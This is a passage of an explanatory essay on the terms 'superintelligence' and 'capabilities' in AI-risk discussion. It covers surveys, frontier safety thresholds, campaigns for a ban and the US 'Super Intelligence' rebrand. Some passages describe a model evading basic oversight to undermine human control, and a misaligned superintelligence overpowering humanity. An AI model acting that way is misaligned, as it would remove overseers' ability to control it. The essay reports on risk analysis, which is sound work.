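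A longer argument to a willing audience had a different result. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky about the danger of artificial superintelligence. The physicist Greg Kestin then put counterarguments to Soares in a 35-minute conversation, and the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

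Survey respondents estimated how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%, but those figures make the change look bigger than it was, because people chose from seven ranges and the figures are the midpoints of two neighbouring ones. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents didn't change their answer. Newcomers changed their answers the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine gave a higher figure afterwards and none gave a lower one. None of the ten self-described experts raised their figure, and two lowered it.

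This audience chose to come to an evening event with that title, and 93% of them already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Some may have felt pressure to raise their estimates after listening to Soares, even in an anonymous poll. No comparison audience heard the same case in terms of capabilities. Still, the event shows that talking about superintelligence need not put newcomers off, at least when they have come to hear about it and the speaker has an hour to explain.

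It doesn't contradict Trippenbach and colleagues, who compared how well single sentences get the general public to act. Someone can raise their estimate of the risk and still care more about their job. Krakovna's advice is about discussions of AI risk, which in this respect are more like the Harvard event than a petition.

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, suggests that a warning such as "Superintelligence is coming, so we need to enact strict regulation" may lose its call for regulation as it spreads. The remaining message could excite investors and speed up AI development. The study didn't measure whether this happens. If it does, Krakovna's wording would do little to prevent it, since "AI with superhuman capabilities is coming" would appeal to investors just as much.

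### Experts

Krakovna often has researchers in mind, and they may misunderstand the argument differently from the public. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with a background in machine learning, most of them academics. The survey defined AGI as AI that is better at science, technology, engineering and mathematics research than the best human scientists. This defines AGI by its capabilities, much as Krakovna recommends.

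The experts still disagreed. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, 37% that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own, and 35% that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Their disagreements concern what goals capable systems will have and whether people can control them, and a clear definition of what the systems can do doesn't settle either question. No respondent received a definition in terms of intelligence, so the survey can't show whether the capability definition reduced the disagreement.

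Some of the written comments fit Krakovna's account of how people misunderstand the risk. One respondent, asked for the top misconception about the risk, named the idea that AGI will become conscious and try to eliminate humans, as in films. Another objected that current language models lack depth and have no motivations. Field published only a selection of the comments, so it's unclear how common either view is.

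Instrumental convergence is the usual reason to expect a conflict between AI and people, but 63% of respondents, and 70% of the academics among them, had never heard of it or had only heard the name. The 21% reported in the abstract is the share who said they knew the idea well or fairly well, though the abstract gives the impression that only 21% had heard of it.

People who knew the concept better were somewhat less likely to think the risks overstated. The correlation was weak (−0.23), and the causation could go in either direction, since people who worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Field also gave respondents one of four short readings, including a sober case for concern by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner and, as a baseline, a magazine article that didn't mention AGI. None had a statistically significant effect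 on their views. Only 87 people got that far in the survey, or about 22 per reading, so the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

Field emailed the survey to 1,090 people, and about 10% answered. People interested in AI safety were probably more likely to reply, so the share of machine learning researchers who don't know what instrumental convergence is may be higher than the survey's 63%. A speaker who tells these researchers that AI will have superhuman capabilities still has to explain why it would use those capabilities against anyone.

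## Which words laboratories, campaigners and governments have used since

Since 2023, AI companies have settled on the word "capabilities" in their safety policies. Campaigners who want to stop the most advanced AI mostly say "superintelligence", and in September 2026 the US government adopted "Super Intelligence" as its name for AI of every kind. Krakovna's post probably had little influence on these choices. Toby Shevlane and colleagues had already proposed testing models for "dangerous capabilities" in May 2023, three months before her post.

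### How a capability threshold works

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer plans to take extra precautions. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, and the policies have such thresholds in common.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the policy for Google DeepMind's models, calls its main thresholds critical capability levels. To set one, Google works out how a model could lead to severe harm and then identifies the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. One threshold covers manipulation, which is on Krakovna's list of general capabilities. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, and if this would reasonably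 result in additional harm "at severe scale" compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls the threshold exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage.

Google tests a new frontier model against the thresholds before first releasing it outside the company. Testers try to give the model the kind of software and computing power that users might add later. They also set an "alert threshold" slightly below each critical level, because a model could otherwise pass that level between full assessments. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan.

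If the model reaches the critical level itself, Google has to produce a safety case, an argument that its precautions have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. An internal body must accept the argument before Google releases the model. The precautions could include training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring accounts, and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

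Applying this threshold doesn't require an opinion on whether the model understands the people it manipulates. But the threshold is inexact. Google puts no number on "substantially" or "severe", and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis". Google may also conclude that releasing its model would add little risk if another company's public model is equally capable and has few safeguards.

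The manipulation threshold is about people misusing a model, whereas Krakovna was writing about loss of control. Google covers loss of control with a lower tier of threshold, for "stealth and situational awareness". A model reaches it when it is good enough at finding out about its own deployment and getting around basic oversight that Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Google then assesses the risk periodically, and may consider the model's propensities as well as its capabilities.

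Another threshold is close to PASTA, one of the two definitions of general AI in Krakovna's post. A model reaches it when it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that is trying to improve AI, at roughly the same cost. This is much narrower than automating all of science, but unlike PASTA, it specifies whose work the model must automate and at what cost. Google recommends stronger security for this threshold than for any other, because a thief with enough computing power might soon use such a model to develop far more powerful ones.

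Company policies therefore use Krakovna's preferred word, "capabilities", more narrowly than she did. Her argument was about general capabilities, while the companies mostly test for particular dangerous ones. This is reasonable, because a company can only test for an ability that somebody has described, but the tests could miss a generally capable system that is dangerous in a way nobody anticipated.

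The thresholds affect what companies release. In early September 2026, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company planned to release the model broadly but initially limit its most powerful cybersecurity capabilities to trusted testers.

### A warning about cryptography

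The joint statement that Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published on 5 December is a good example of a warning about a capability. While testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently discovered mathematical flaws in some of the cryptography that internet security depends on. The companies say the flaws are not an immediate threat to the public. The flaws don't affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which rely on different mathematics.

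The statement also tells readers to move to the newer standards sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought forward their own move from several years away to the first half of 2027. They explain that they test their models' "cryptographic capabilities" "to learn what they can do before we release them". Apart from the abbreviation "AI", the statement doesn't use the word "intelligence".

A bank's security staff can act on the companies' statement without deciding whether the models understand number theory. If the companies had announced that their models were becoming superintelligent at mathematics, the staff would have had to work out what that meant for the bank. But to avoid helping attackers, the companies don't name the algorithms or disclose their methods, so outsiders can't tell from the statement how big an advance the models have made. Different wording wouldn't have supplied those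 details.

It also helped that Anthropic and OpenAI were describing an ability their researchers had already observed, and could say what it threatened. This is harder for people who want to prevent a kind of AI that nobody has built yet.

### Campaigning for a ban

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. More than 100,000 people have signed it, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump.

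The preamble defines superintelligence by performance, as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". Krakovna could object to the word "superintelligence" but hardly to its definition, as with Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

At about the same time, the institute published a survey that asked 2,000 US adults about "superhuman AI". Of those surveyed, 64% said it should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. "Superhuman AI" is nearly Krakovna's phrase, and the institute evidently didn't need the word "intelligence" to get a large majority. But it didn't ask the same question about "superintelligence", and few people would support developing something before it was safe.

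Yudkowsky and Soares also define their terms by performance in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They treat intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting the world and steering it towards a chosen outcome. They define a superintelligence as a mind far better than any human at almost all such work. They argue that developers grow modern AI through training rather than designing it piece by piece, so they can't choose its goals exactly. They expect a superintelligence's goals to differ from ours in ways that are incompatible with human survival. They also expect it to win any conflict, much as we can predict that a strong chess program will beat an amateur without predicting its moves. Because they think nobody would get a second attempt, they want an international agreement to stop anyone from building one.

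The argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* depends very little on the word "superintelligent". The book's American subtitle is *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, and its British one is *The Case Against Superintelligent AI*.

But campaigners have good reasons to say "superintelligence". Several AI companies say they intend to build it, and Meta put the word in the name of its AI laboratory. Campaigners who use the word are naming the companies' stated goal, so the companies can't easily reply that nobody is trying to build it.

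It also gives the campaign a single thing to prohibit. "Superhuman capabilities" is a poor target for a ban because computers have had some of them for decades. Pocket calculators are superhuman at arithmetic, and Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997. A campaigner could ask for a ban on "AI with superhuman capabilities at nearly everything", but most people would prefer a single word to a phrase that long.

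A ban on developing systems that outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks would be hard to write into law, because a regulator could confirm that a system meets that description only after a company had built it. To work, the ban would need limits that a system reaches earlier. These would probably resemble the companies' capability thresholds or restrict the computing power used in training.

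### The US government's "Super Intelligence"

Donald Trump uses the same word for different reasons. On 29 September 2026 he signed an order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" in federal agencies' letters, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) presents the order as inaugurating "The Era of Super Intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's definition, which covers whatever US law already counted as artificial intelligence. That includes any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives people have set, so a spam filter would qualify.

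Trump has explained the choice by saying that the technology is "not artificial, it's super". Officially, the White House says the new term better captures the technology's promise, potential and "rapidly advancing capabilities", which makes AI's capabilities a reason for talking more about intelligence.

A few days before the order, the United States and China had agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents. The White House called the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". It also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

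The Chinese government calls the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and says "AI" throughout the passage of its announcement that *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes alongside the American announcement. China's foreign ministry said it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of the term "super intelligence", according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). The two governments agreed to talk about AI in general, although the American name alone might suggest talks about machines that outperform all humans. The dialogue therefore isn't evidence that either government has accepted the campaigners' argument.

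The rebranding makes "superintelligence" harder for campaigners to use. In early December 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Under the order's definition, that ban would cover spam filters, which Sanders clearly doesn't intend. Congressman Ted Lieu has tried to preserve the older meaning. Giella reports that Lieu guaranteed that, from next year, Congress would call AI "SI" only when it meant a frontier language model that had reached, or was close to, the "high bar of super intelligence". California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

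Trump's order also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*). Until a narrower definition takes effect, anyone writing to a federal agency about AI that far exceeds humans has a practical reason to say "superhuman capabilities", one Krakovna could not have foreseen.

Litt (2026), in *Why Trump's Rebrand of Artificial Intelligence to Super Intelligent Matters*, thinks the language already put "far too much emphasis on intelligence" and too little on artifice before the order. Krakovna would agree that it overemphasizes intelligence, but she wants people to focus on what the systems can do, and reminding them that the systems are artificial doesn't help much with that.

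### Using both vocabularies

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang use "superintelligence" in the title but find "AGI" too vague for national security policy. They point instead to three capabilities: sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research. These could arrive at different times and call for different responses. For example, a government worried about virology might restrict who can use a model's biological skills, but that would not limit automated AI research.

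They keep "superintelligence" in its usual sense. Much of their strategy is about states that fear a rival will get there first and may threaten to sabotage the rival's projects, so they need a name for what the states are racing towards. It seems sensible to use specific terms for the abilities that need a response soon and a general one for the eventual result. The weak point is the connection between the two, because nobody knows whether automated AI research would lead to superintelligence, or how quickly.

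Wang, who is now Meta's chief AI officer, has since warned of superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field", in a passage Giella quotes. There is no scale on which anything could be a thousand times smarter than a person, and "a thousand times more capable" is no clearer. Krakovna hoped that talking about competence would encourage people to specify its level, but they can evidently talk about it without doing so.

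In 2026, Ryan Burnell and colleagues at Google tried to make the idea of general intelligence more specific by dividing it into ten cognitive abilities, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Researchers would test an AI system on a range of tasks for each ability and compare its results with those of a broad sample of people. The resulting profile might show that a system does better than most adults on memory tasks and worse than most on social ones.

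These standards answer much of Krakovna's complaint that intelligence can become a "mythical ideal" no actual system could meet, because a system can meet each of them and people can check whether it does. Some of the abstraction remains, because "reasoning" is also a broad term and researchers still have to decide which tasks measure it.

The profile is less useful for judging catastrophic risk. Its categories come from the study of human minds, and an AI system has some advantages with no human equivalent, such as being able to run as thousands of copies at once. The profile also doesn't show which combination of abilities would let a system escape control. But Burnell and colleagues were measuring progress towards AGI, and Krakovna's advice never applied to research into aspects of intelligence.

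### Krakovna's own later usage

Krakovna doesn't seem to have published anything further on terminology. In her post she writes "general AI" and never "AGI", but in February 2025 she and her colleagues at Google DeepMind released a short course on "AGI safety". One of the first talks, which introduces the argument about risk, is titled "We are on a path to superhuman capabilities". She presumably uses the field's usual name so that students can find the course, and she follows her own advice when she gets to the argument.
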